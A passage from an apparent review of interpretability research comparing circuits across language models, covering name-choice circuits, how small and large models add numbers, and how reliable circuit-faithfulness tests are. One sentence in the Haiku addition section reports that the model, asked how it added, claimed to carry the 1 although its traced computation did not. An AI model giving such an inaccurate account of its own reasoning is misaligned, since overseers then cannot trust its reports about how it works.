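Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, measured how concentrated the circuit is in two model families by removing heads in order of importance until the logit difference fell by 80%. This took two to five heads in three Pythia models, but only one head in each of three Qwen2.5 models. Venkatesh attributes the greater concentration in Qwen2.5 to grouped-query attention, which saves memory by having several heads share the same keys and values.

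This comparison isn't quite like for like. Removing one set of shared values in these Qwen2.5 models affects six or seven heads at once. In the two larger ones, the critical head is also in the first layer, and removing first-layer values destroyed their recall of facts as well. It may therefore do general processing that any task needs. Venkatesh checked that removing a random head from a middle layer did no harm, but this doesn't rule out a general role for the first layer. (In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the critical head is in the last layer.)

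Venkatesh reports a starting logit difference of 0.29 for Pythia-160M, while Dahiya and Blondin report 3.79. The two papers use different prompts, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Until the gap is explained, the results are weak evidence about how these models choose a name. As Venkatesh acknowledges, the two families also differ in their training data and methods, so the effect of shared values remains untested.

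### Circuit, parts or strategy?

Better evidence of a common strategy comes from following models through training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, extracted circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at many points in training. Name movers appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens whatever the model's size, during or just before the models learned the task. Individual heads later lost their roles to others, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same. Copy-suppression heads helped the Pythia models by lowering the score of the repeated name, whereas in GPT-2 small they hurt performance by lowering the score of the correct name.

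Dahiya and Blondin found that early in training, when only half of the strategy is in place, Pythia models prefer the wrong name. At its lowest point, Pythia-160M chose the right name only 31.7% of the time, even though its general predictions were still improving. Accuracy also fell below chance in nine further training runs. The researchers traced part of this preference to heads that copy the repeated name. When they changed the name that these heads read at the first "John", the heads promoted the new name instead.

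At this stage, the head that later suppresses the repeated name gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention. Dahiya and Blondin replaced this head in the early model with its fully trained version, and did the same for the corresponding heads in two larger models. This change produced 35–68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring. Two separately trained GPT-2 models and an OLMo model went through related reversals, though Dahiya and Blondin don't assume the circuits are the same.

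Models most reliably share the overall strategy of copying a name from the text and using the repetition to suppress the wrong one. The kinds of heads that carry out this strategy also recur, but their importance and even the direction of their effect vary. The evidence for the whole circuit, including its specific connections, is good only for GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, two closely related models from the same developer, and even there the negative name movers behave differently. For a new model, Wang and colleagues' circuit is a useful guide to which mechanisms to look for, but researchers would still have to find out which heads implement them and how those heads connect.

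## How do small networks and large language models add numbers?

Addition is a cleaner test case than choosing a name, because the right answer depends only on the two numbers. A network could still find that answer in many ways, such as storing every sum in a table, adding digit by digit with carries, or turning the numbers into angles and adding those. Researchers understand the angle method best, because small transformers trained on clock arithmetic use it.

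### Adding on a clock

On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2 because the count starts again after 12, which is called addition modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113. Each prompt had three tokens, *a*, *b* and "=", and the answer was the remainder after dividing *a* + *b* by 113. The numbers were arbitrary tokens, so nothing in the prompt showed that 5 comes after 4.

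The main model trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly but still failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues then found that the trained model adds numbers by representing them as angles and adding the angles. On a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°, this method would put 9 at 270° and 5 at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock.

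The model stores an angle *x* as two coordinates, cos *x* and sin *x*. Adding the coordinates of two points doesn't add their angles, but multiplying them in the right combinations does:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y, \qquad \sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y$$

For 9 and 5, the first formula gives 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866. These are the coordinates of 60°.

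For addition modulo *p*, the model places the number *a* at the angle 2π*ka*/*p*, where the whole number *k* sets how many times the numbers wind round the circle. It then compares the angle of the sum with the angle of every possible answer *c*:

$$\cos\tfrac{2\pi k(a+b)}{p}\cos\tfrac{2\pi kc}{p} + \sin\tfrac{2\pi k(a+b)}{p}\sin\tfrac{2\pi kc}{p} = \cos\tfrac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

The result is 1 when *c* is the right answer. On the 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, 2 o'clock scores 1, its neighbours score 0.87 and 8 o'clock scores −1. With 113 numbers, some wrong answer would always score 0.998, so a single wave hardly separates it from the right one. The model therefore adds several waves:

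$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\tfrac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

The main model used five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. All five waves peak at the right answer, but they rarely peak together anywhere else. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

This formula explained 95% of the variance in the model's logits across all 1.4 million combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*. Most neurons also fitted the account. For 433 of the 512, a simple combination of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in their activity. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits seriously harmed performance. When everything else was removed, the loss fell by 70%, so the parts of the logits that the account leaves out were evidently doing slight harm.

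The researchers also used the five frequencies to follow the circuit through training. The model began to rely on them after about 1,400 passes, and the circuit grew for thousands of passes before accuracy on new pairs suddenly jumped. This jump, called grokking, came when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers that had been interfering.

Other architectures can learn a similar method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network trained on pictures of numbers also learned periodic features and combined them using trigonometric identities.

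### The pizza method

The clock method must multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention can do because its weights depend on the tokens. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add modulo 59 without this ability. They forced its heads to attend equally to all positions, so the MLP received only a sum of the two numbers' vectors.

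This network also placed the numbers on circles, but it worked with the midpoint between the two points. With *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, the midpoint is

$$\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 210°, halfway between the centre and the rim. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is on the rim at 30°. Both midpoints are on the same line through the centre, as are those of all other pairs that add up to 2 on the clock. The network can therefore find the answer by finding which line the midpoint is on, much like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of topping is on.

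The midpoint gives half the angle of the sum, and the network has to double it. It can do this with absolute values, since |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, and MLP neurons can easily compute an absolute value. The score for answer *c* is then approximately

$$\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The second factor is the clock's score. The first scales that score according to how far apart the two numbers are, and it is zero when they are directly opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the clock, as is the midpoint of 11 and 5, so the method can't distinguish these pairs although their sums differ. Using several circles solves the problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The network got 32.8% of sums right with only its strongest circle and 91.4% with three.

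When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. Without the pizza formula for comparison, 75% would have seemed like a fairly good fit, so a fit of that quality is weak evidence for a particular algorithm.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention between fixed and normal. Networks with more normal attention tended to learn the clock and those with less tended to learn the pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Some seemed to combine the two. All of these networks gave the right answer to every test sum. Others used neither method. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks, and 6–12% of the deeper ones, passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted curve, and the researchers did not work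 out how these networks add.

Networks trained on the same data can therefore learn different algorithms for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these different solutions all implement a single abstract algorithm. The two claims are compatible, because clock and pizza both place the numbers on circles and use waves that reinforce each other at the answer. They differ in how they combine the two numbers, and an intervention on the network would test that step.

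A shared method can also be hard to recognize. Earlier studies of networks that *multiply* modulo *p* found a mixture of all frequencies and no obvious circles. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the order in which researchers had listed the numbers. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat. Since 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁷, which equals 3¹, or 3. (The ordinary product is 24, which leaves a remainder of 3.) Multiplying the numbers therefore only requires adding their exponents. When the numbers are listed by exponent, the network's embedding again uses only a few frequencies.

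### Finding the numbers first

In many problems, a model has to find the numbers before it can add them. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19", with addition modulo 59. In other problems, the sum contained two variables or none.

The model solves these problems with a modified induction circuit. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable before it and stores that variable's identity, while the final "=" collects the two items to add. In the second layer, "=" attends to the number whose stored variable matches one of those items, here 17. An ordinary induction head would make 17 more likely as the next token, but this one passes it to an MLP, which adds it to 19.

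The same MLP does the addition when the problem gives both numbers directly. Its input is nearly the same in both cases. It is a sum of the two numbers' vectors, which is also what the pizza method starts from. Exoo and colleagues ran only the part of the model that adds, without the attention pattern that finds the numbers, and it got 99.94% of all pairs right. The full model got 99.4% right on number pairs it had never seen, either with variables or without. It learned to add before it learned to look up variables. Most of this analysis covers one training run, but it is a clear example of two well-known circuits working in sequence.

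In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) copied the weights of a small network that adds six-digit numbers into a larger network, then trained the larger one mainly on subtraction. The larger network used the inserted circuits for both addition and subtraction.

### Waves in pretrained models

Circles can also help a language model with ordinary addition. The total doesn't start again at 12 or 113, but its last digit starts again after 9, so 6 + 9 ends in 5. A circle with a period of 10 can therefore give the last digit, and combining that digit with the approximate size of the sum can give the full answer.

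In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found this division of labour in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. After they fine-tuned it on sums of numbers up to 260, it was right 99.7% of the time. They then measured how much each layer raised the logit of every number from 0 to 520, and split the result into waves along the number line.

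For "Put together 15 and 93", one layer promoted all even numbers, and others promoted every fifth or tenth number. Long waves favoured numbers near the answer, 108. The sum of the five strongest waves peaked at exactly 108.

The researchers filtered these waves out of the layers' outputs to test whether the model depends on them. The table shows the model's accuracy after filtering. Short waves have a period of about 10 or less.

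| Filtered layers | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without long waves in the MLP layers, the model was often wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in the attention layers, its errors were smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLP layers estimate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly do the modular addition. The evidence for the two kinds of wave is strong, but the claim about attention is less secure because attention also carries the original numbers to the end of the prompt, and the filter may have removed some of that information too.

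The short waves came from pretraining on text. GPT-2 XL trained on the same sums from random weights reached 94.4% accuracy without developing them, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2 small trained the same way reached only 54%. But when it started with pretrained embeddings for the number tokens and learned everything else from scratch, it reached 100% in all five runs.

Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, which they prompted with a few examples instead of fine-tuning. They could not look inside GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but every wrong answer they found from these two models was off by a multiple of 10. This fits their account, though any method that handles the last digit separately would produce the same pattern.

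### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three models without fine-tuning: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models added numbers from 0 to 99, with accuracies of 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe each number's vector as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100:

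$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\,\Big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\,\Big]^{\top}$$

The matrix *C* maps these nine values into the residual stream. With only one circle, the shape would be a helix, like a spring. Position along its axis would give the number's size, and position around the coil would give the remainder after dividing the number by the circle's period.

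The researchers tested the description by activation patching. They ran GPT-J on a prompt with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation at that number with the fitted helix for the right one. The table shows how much this raised the logit of the right sum at the best layer for each method.

| Patched in | Rise in logit | Share of full effect |
|---|---|---|
| The actual activation | 8.34 | 100% |
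| Helix | 7.21 | 86% |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 82% |
| Standard nine-dimensional summary | 6.13 | 74% |
| Polynomial in *a* | 3.09 | 37% |

The helix did better than a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions, which is good evidence that it captures what GPT-J uses for addition. Removing the helix did about as much damage as removing the whole activation. The helix did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so GPT-J probably represents more about a number than the helix captures.

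In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. The model still completed 80% of the prompts with only 1% of the neurons intact and the others mean-ablated. Replacing the inputs to the intact neurons with fitted waves preserved about three-quarters of that performance.

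Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, but they acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, which is the step that distinguishes the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm. Any method that adds correctly could leave a helix for the sum in the residual stream, so finding one doesn't show how the model computed the sum. They also found the sum's helix less important in Llama than in the other two models.

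### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about some of the same models. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters add, subtract, multiply and divide, using "226 − 68 =" as their running example.

In Llama-3-8B, a circuit made of a few attention heads and most of the MLP layers kept 96% of the full model's arithmetic performance, measured by the logit of the right answer, when everything else was mean-ablated. The attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last token, and the MLPs from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. Only about 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, were necessary for high faithfulness.

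Each of these neurons seemed to follow a simple rule. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of the numbers in that range. Others were active under different conditions, such as when the first number was even. No single rule gives 158, but many neurons each raise its logit slightly, and these increases add up. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. They counted a match when the prompts that most activated a neuron overlapped with the rule by more than 60%.

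They then switched off the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on prompts to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and fell less on other prompts. They also selected neurons for each prompt from all the rules that applied to it. Removing a small number of these neurons had a much larger effect than removing the same number at random. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer selected this way reduced accuracy almost to zero.

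Prompts that Llama-3-8B got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than those it got right, so its mistakes didn't come from a shortage of rules. But the neurons for the wrong prompts gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

The 96% figure measures how much of the performance the selected parts preserve with their real activations left in place, so it doesn't test the rules. The 91% figure is the share of neurons that roughly fit a category the researchers chose. The ablations are better evidence for the rules. They show that the rules pick out the neurons that matter for a prompt, but not that the model would still add correctly if each neuron did exactly what its rule describes.

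### Two paths to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the sum with its exact last digit. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced this computation with attribution graphs, which give a partial picture of how features influence one another. On one path, features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

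The estimate determines the tens digit, so the model does not have to carry a 1 as people do on paper. But when the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1.

The last-digit feature is also active outside written sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, because the year is the volume number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. In "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 support an intermediate result rather than the final answer. These are single cases, so we can't infer from them what share of Haiku's additions work this way, but the swap shows that the feature affects the last digit as its description implies.

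In *a geometric calculator*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes a similar use of general arithmetic in questions about months. To add 6 and 8 in such a question, a language model adds them on circles of period 2, 5 and 10 at the same time. Together the results represent 14, which the model still has to turn into a month. Goodfire supports this by steering the model along all the circles at once, but it made the circles many times larger than normal, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what the model ordinarily does.

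### Do these accounts conflict?

Much of the disagreement comes from describing the same neurons at different points. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the neurons' inputs, before the nonlinear function, while Nikankin and colleagues looked at their activity afterwards. A threshold turns a wave into a rule. Take an invented neuron that receives

$$\cos\tfrac{2\pi(a+b-5)}{10} - 0.9$$

and is active only when this is positive. For sums that end in 5, the value is 0.1. For sums that end in 4 or 6, it is about −0.09, and for the others it is lower still. The neuron's input is a wave, but its activity follows the rule "the sum ends in 5". With a period of 100 and a peak at 95, the same arrangement gives a neuron for sums from 88 to 102.

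The features in Haiku could arise in the same way. The researchers' dictionary is trained to describe activations with a few active features at a time, so it might split a smooth computation on a circle into what looks like a table of digit pairs. Haiku does represent character counts on a smooth curve, but it could also have a real table for addition. Changing one feature in one prompt can't distinguish the two.

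Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features but think these are only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the clock may be one of several methods working together. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue more generally that compact circuits and heuristics coexist in the same model.

Researchers still disagree over how organised the process is. In the clock account, the MLPs first compute the sum and then read it out. In the heuristics account, many independent rules each add support for certain answers, and the combined result isn't guaranteed to be right for every pair of numbers. The large models' imperfect accuracy fits the heuristics account better, although a noisy clock would also make mistakes. Both would count as algorithmic under the working definition used here, since rules such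 as "the first number is even" refer only to numerical properties. Nikankin and colleagues reserve "algorithm" for a single procedure that works on every input.

### What the mistakes look like

Errors give some indirect evidence about mechanisms. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from one-digit numbers to three-digit by four-digit numbers. They began with Wen and colleagues' account of addition errors, in which a model computes a noisy version of the carry and then rounds it down. In 43 + 26, the units add to 9, which is 0.9 of a carry. A little noise could push this above 1 and turn 69 into 79. Wen and colleagues found that errors in ten-digit addition cluster near these rounding boundaries.

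Multiplication errors did not follow this pattern. In Qwen3.5-2B, the best-fitting version of the carry account predicted error rates worse than a flat average did. When the model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time. Wrong digits chosen at random would match 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity.

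| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Problems correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Bolton and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.5-2B tracks a digit's parity more reliably than its exact value. This could happen if the model represents each digit with separate waves, including one of period 2, and the other waves fail first. But they examined only answers, not activations, and the effect was absent in Llama and Gemma. Those two models were also much less accurate, so they may have been close to guessing on the harder problems. In the highest digits of Qwen3.5-2B's answers, most errors were off by one, which looks more like a faulty carry.

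### What toy and large models have in common

Periodic representations of numbers are the best-supported similarity between small networks and large language models. Small transformers trained on modular addition often develop them, and researchers have found them in every large model discussed here whose number representations they examined directly. Successor heads use similar representations, the "mod 10" features that Gould and colleagues found. In both small and large models, several waves combine to identify an answer that no one wave could identify alone.

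In the toy models, the periods come from the task, and the particular frequencies have no special meaning. Language models have periods of 2, 5 and 10, which match the decimal system, and they learn these from text before anyone trains them on sums. GPT-2 XL did not develop short waves when it learned ordinary addition from scratch, which suggests that the toy result does not transfer to every task that involves adding. Large models also need to represent a number's size, which addition on a clock does not require.

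Much less is known about whether the models combine numbers in the same way. For the main toy model, a formula with five waves accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits. No comparable formula exists for a large model, where the step that produces the sum remains the least understood. It is also uncertain how attention and MLPs divide the computation. Zhou and colleagues attribute modular addition mainly to attention in GPT-2 XL, while Kantamneni and Tegmark find that MLPs do most of the computation in GPT-J.

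Most of the detailed evidence comes from models that store a number such as 226 as a single token and answer in one step. Models that read numbers digit by digit, such as Qwen and Gemma, also need a way to combine the digits. A model that writes out its working can break a long sum into easier ones.

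## How good is the evidence that two models share a circuit?

Two models can share a circuit in at least four senses, each stronger than the last. In the case of induction, a weaker sense can hold even when the next one fails.

| Claim | Evidence needed | How it can hold without the next claim |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | Both models give the same answers | Both complete a second "Alan" with "Turing", but one looks back at the first "Alan Turing" and the other has memorised the pair |
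| Same attention pattern | Heads in both models attend to the same tokens | Both heads attend to the token after an earlier copy, but one promotes that token and the other passes on the copy's position, as in GPT-2 small's name circuit |
| Same causal role | Changing the heads' outputs has the same effects | Both heads promote the token, but one finds it by K-composition and the other by Q-composition |
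| Same algorithm in the weights | The weights carry out each step in the same way | – |

Two models can behave identically but use different mechanisms. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs match for every input at a chosen delay, so input–output tests at that delay cannot distinguish them. Also recording one internal unit distinguishes them with odds of about 20 to 1 after 17 trials.

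A claim that two circuits implement the same algorithm also needs to specify the level of detail. K-composition and Q-composition count as one algorithm if the description is only "find an earlier copy and promote what followed", but not if it includes how the head finds its target. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formalizes this point by treating an interpretation as a simplified causal model that reproduces a circuit's output to within a chosen error. Under this definition, a circuit has many interpretations and can share an interpretation with many other circuits.

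### Faithfulness depends on the test

Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing a name kept 87% of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with small changes in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The score rose substantially when they ablated connections between heads instead of whole heads. It fell when they used activations from other prompts instead of averages, or when they ignored the token positions that the circuit specifies. Ablating connections at specific positions, which is closest to the original hypothesis, gave a median score well over 100%.

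Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4.0 logits on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit prefers it by 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging before dividing gives a very different score from dividing before averaging:

$$\frac{3.0+1.0}{4.0+0.1}\approx 98\%, \qquad \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3.0}{4.0}+\frac{1.0}{0.1}\right)\approx 538\%$$

Wang and colleagues averaged first, which is the more cautious choice here. However, large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit matched the model well on average but poorly on many individual prompts.

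Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program instead of trained, so its algorithm was known. It calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only position information. Zeroing this connection destroys that information, which suggests the connection belongs to the circuit. But if its activation is replaced with one from another prompt, nothing changes, because the positions are the same in both prompts, and the connection appears not to belong. Working out positions is part of the task only under the first test. Faithfulness scores for two models are therefore comparable only if researchers used the same test for both, and the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed each used a different one.

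A circuit's accuracy also depends on which connections researchers keep. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping every outgoing connection from a circuit's parts, instead of only the selected ones, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Zeroing can also make a general-purpose signal look specific to a task. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) identified 12 MLP neurons in the small model Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to help it name capital cities. Zeroing them cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing, and the effect carried over to new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations hardly varied between questions. Finding such neurons in two models would show that both rely on a roughly constant signal,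 but not that they recall capitals in the same way.

### Other parts compensate

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused GPT-2 small to develop backup name movers. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing one attention layer could make another compensate even in models trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for this kind of compensation.

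If a head directly adds *d* to the right token's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only Δ, the share that the rest of the model restores is

$$1-\frac{\Delta}{d}$$

If a head adds 2 to a token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.5, the model has compensated for 75% of the head's effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found partial compensation for many heads in the later layers of several models, including heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. No attention or MLP layer follows those heads, so the compensation must come from the final rescaling of the residual stream rather than from a spare head.

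Some apparent backup is a side effect of another mechanism. McDougall and colleagues calculated that the two negative name movers account for 39% of the recovery after GPT-2 small's name movers are removed. The negative name movers normally lower the score of "Mary", and they lower it less once the model predicts "Mary" less strongly.

Two models may share a head's role even if removing the head damages only one of them, because the other may compensate better for the loss. Measuring the head's output directly, or removing several heads together, can help distinguish compensation from a difference in the head's role.

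### Several circuits can fit the same data

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of how more than one circuit can explain the same behavior. Two parts, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A alone reproduces the output perfectly, and so does B alone. These two circuits are the same size, so looking for the smallest one doesn't decide between them. Intervening on one part at a time shows that the circuit must include both. If the input is 0 and an experimenter sets A to 1, the real system outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B outputs 0. Setting B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way.

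*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found the same problem in small trained networks, where the usual criteria did not single out one explanation at any stage of the analysis. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), Chen, Jin and colleagues extended the result to GPT-2. They searched for circuits that could choose the right name with all connections outside the circuit set to zero, and penalised each new circuit for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, were both right 100% of the time but shared only 96 connections. A set of 20 circuits had only 11 connections common to all.

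Chen and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism is responsible for the task, and that the alternatives, unlike backup heads, are all active in normal operation. That may be too strong, because their test requires only that the right name score higher than the wrong one, and some circuits may pass it by a method the full model doesn't use. Their smallest circuit is a likely example. Its three connections run from the input through the first MLP to the value input of head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, and on to the output, and it is right 86.7% of the time. With its query and key inputs zeroed, head 10.7 should attend evenly to every token, and so suppress "John", which appears twice, more than "Mary", which appears once. That gives the right answer, although in the full model the same head lowers the score of the right name.

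A stricter criterion reduces the ambiguity. When Chen and colleagues used a different search method and required circuits to match the model's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap between two circuits rose from 6.4% to 34%.

Yavuz found similar ambiguity among neurons, using two-step questions such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. In three small models, patching 12 neurons with activations from the first step made the model prefer the intermediate answer, "France", in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. This happened mostly when the model had been unsure, in 13 of 15 cases compared with 4 of 13 when it was more confident. (Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.)

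### Heads do other work on ordinary text

Most circuit studies test heads on a narrow set of prompts, but Luger and colleagues examined what three heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do across a wide range of text.

Gurnee and colleagues had identified an attention head that helps measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. The same head also joins the two tokens of a year, attending from "776" to "1" in "1776", and the pieces of long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three jobs, which is good evidence that the head is polysemantic. Unexpectedly, when joining the tokens of years, it attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

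Earlier work found that the answer-selection head picks out the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. They included sentiment classification and dialogue between two speakers. The head seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant and copy it. Its activations form one continuous cloud. Features for different kinds of relevant content are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream but become similar after the head's key matrix transforms them. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general job, though they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test.

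The same-set suppression head attends less from a country to its own cities than to foreign ones. In 98% of 185 sentences that listed four of a country's cities and one foreign city, the country's name attended most to the foreign city. The weights fit this behaviour. The residual stream vectors for a country and its own cities have a mean cosine similarity of 0.17, but the similarity between the head's query for the country and its keys for those cities is negative (−0.47). The pattern is much less clear on ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", because an earlier head had written features for Zambia there. Changing "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

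If heads in two models both compared line breaks, tests on fixed-width text would make them look the same, even if only one also handled years and long words. Narrow tests can also miss similarities. Two answer-selection heads might look unrelated if researchers tested one on multiple-choice questions and the other on dialogue.

### Six models that choose the right name

He and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture, trained by Stanford researchers with one recipe and different random seeds. All six choose the right name at least 98.9% of the time. The experiment used pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, so that the right answers differ. The researchers patched the last-token outputs of a set of heads, *S*, from one prompt into the other. The patch succeeds if the model then prefers the first prompt's answer. If μ_S is the success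 rate, the circuit size at a threshold τ is the number of heads in the smallest set that passes it:

$$M_\tau = \min\{\,|S| : \mu_S > \tau\,\}$$

For each model, they chose the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 2¹⁴ = 16,384 subsets on 2,048 prompt pairs, which took 33.6 million interventions per model. They also tested every pair among all 144 heads.

| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest set above 90% |
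|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 8.7, 9.0 |

GPT-2 small needs three heads, all of them S-inhibition heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit. Each of the other models needs two, and in each of them only one pair is enough. (Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, so head 8.6 in GPT-2 small has no special link to head 8.6 in another model.)

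The difference between GPT-2 small and the rest is large, but some differences among the other five depend on the threshold. At a 95% threshold, two of them need three heads and three still need two. The model with seed 21 went from two heads to three and back to two during the second half of its training. Its accuracy hardly changed, and its best pair's success rate stayed between 93.7% and 96.3%, so a different circuit size need not mean a substantially different circuit.

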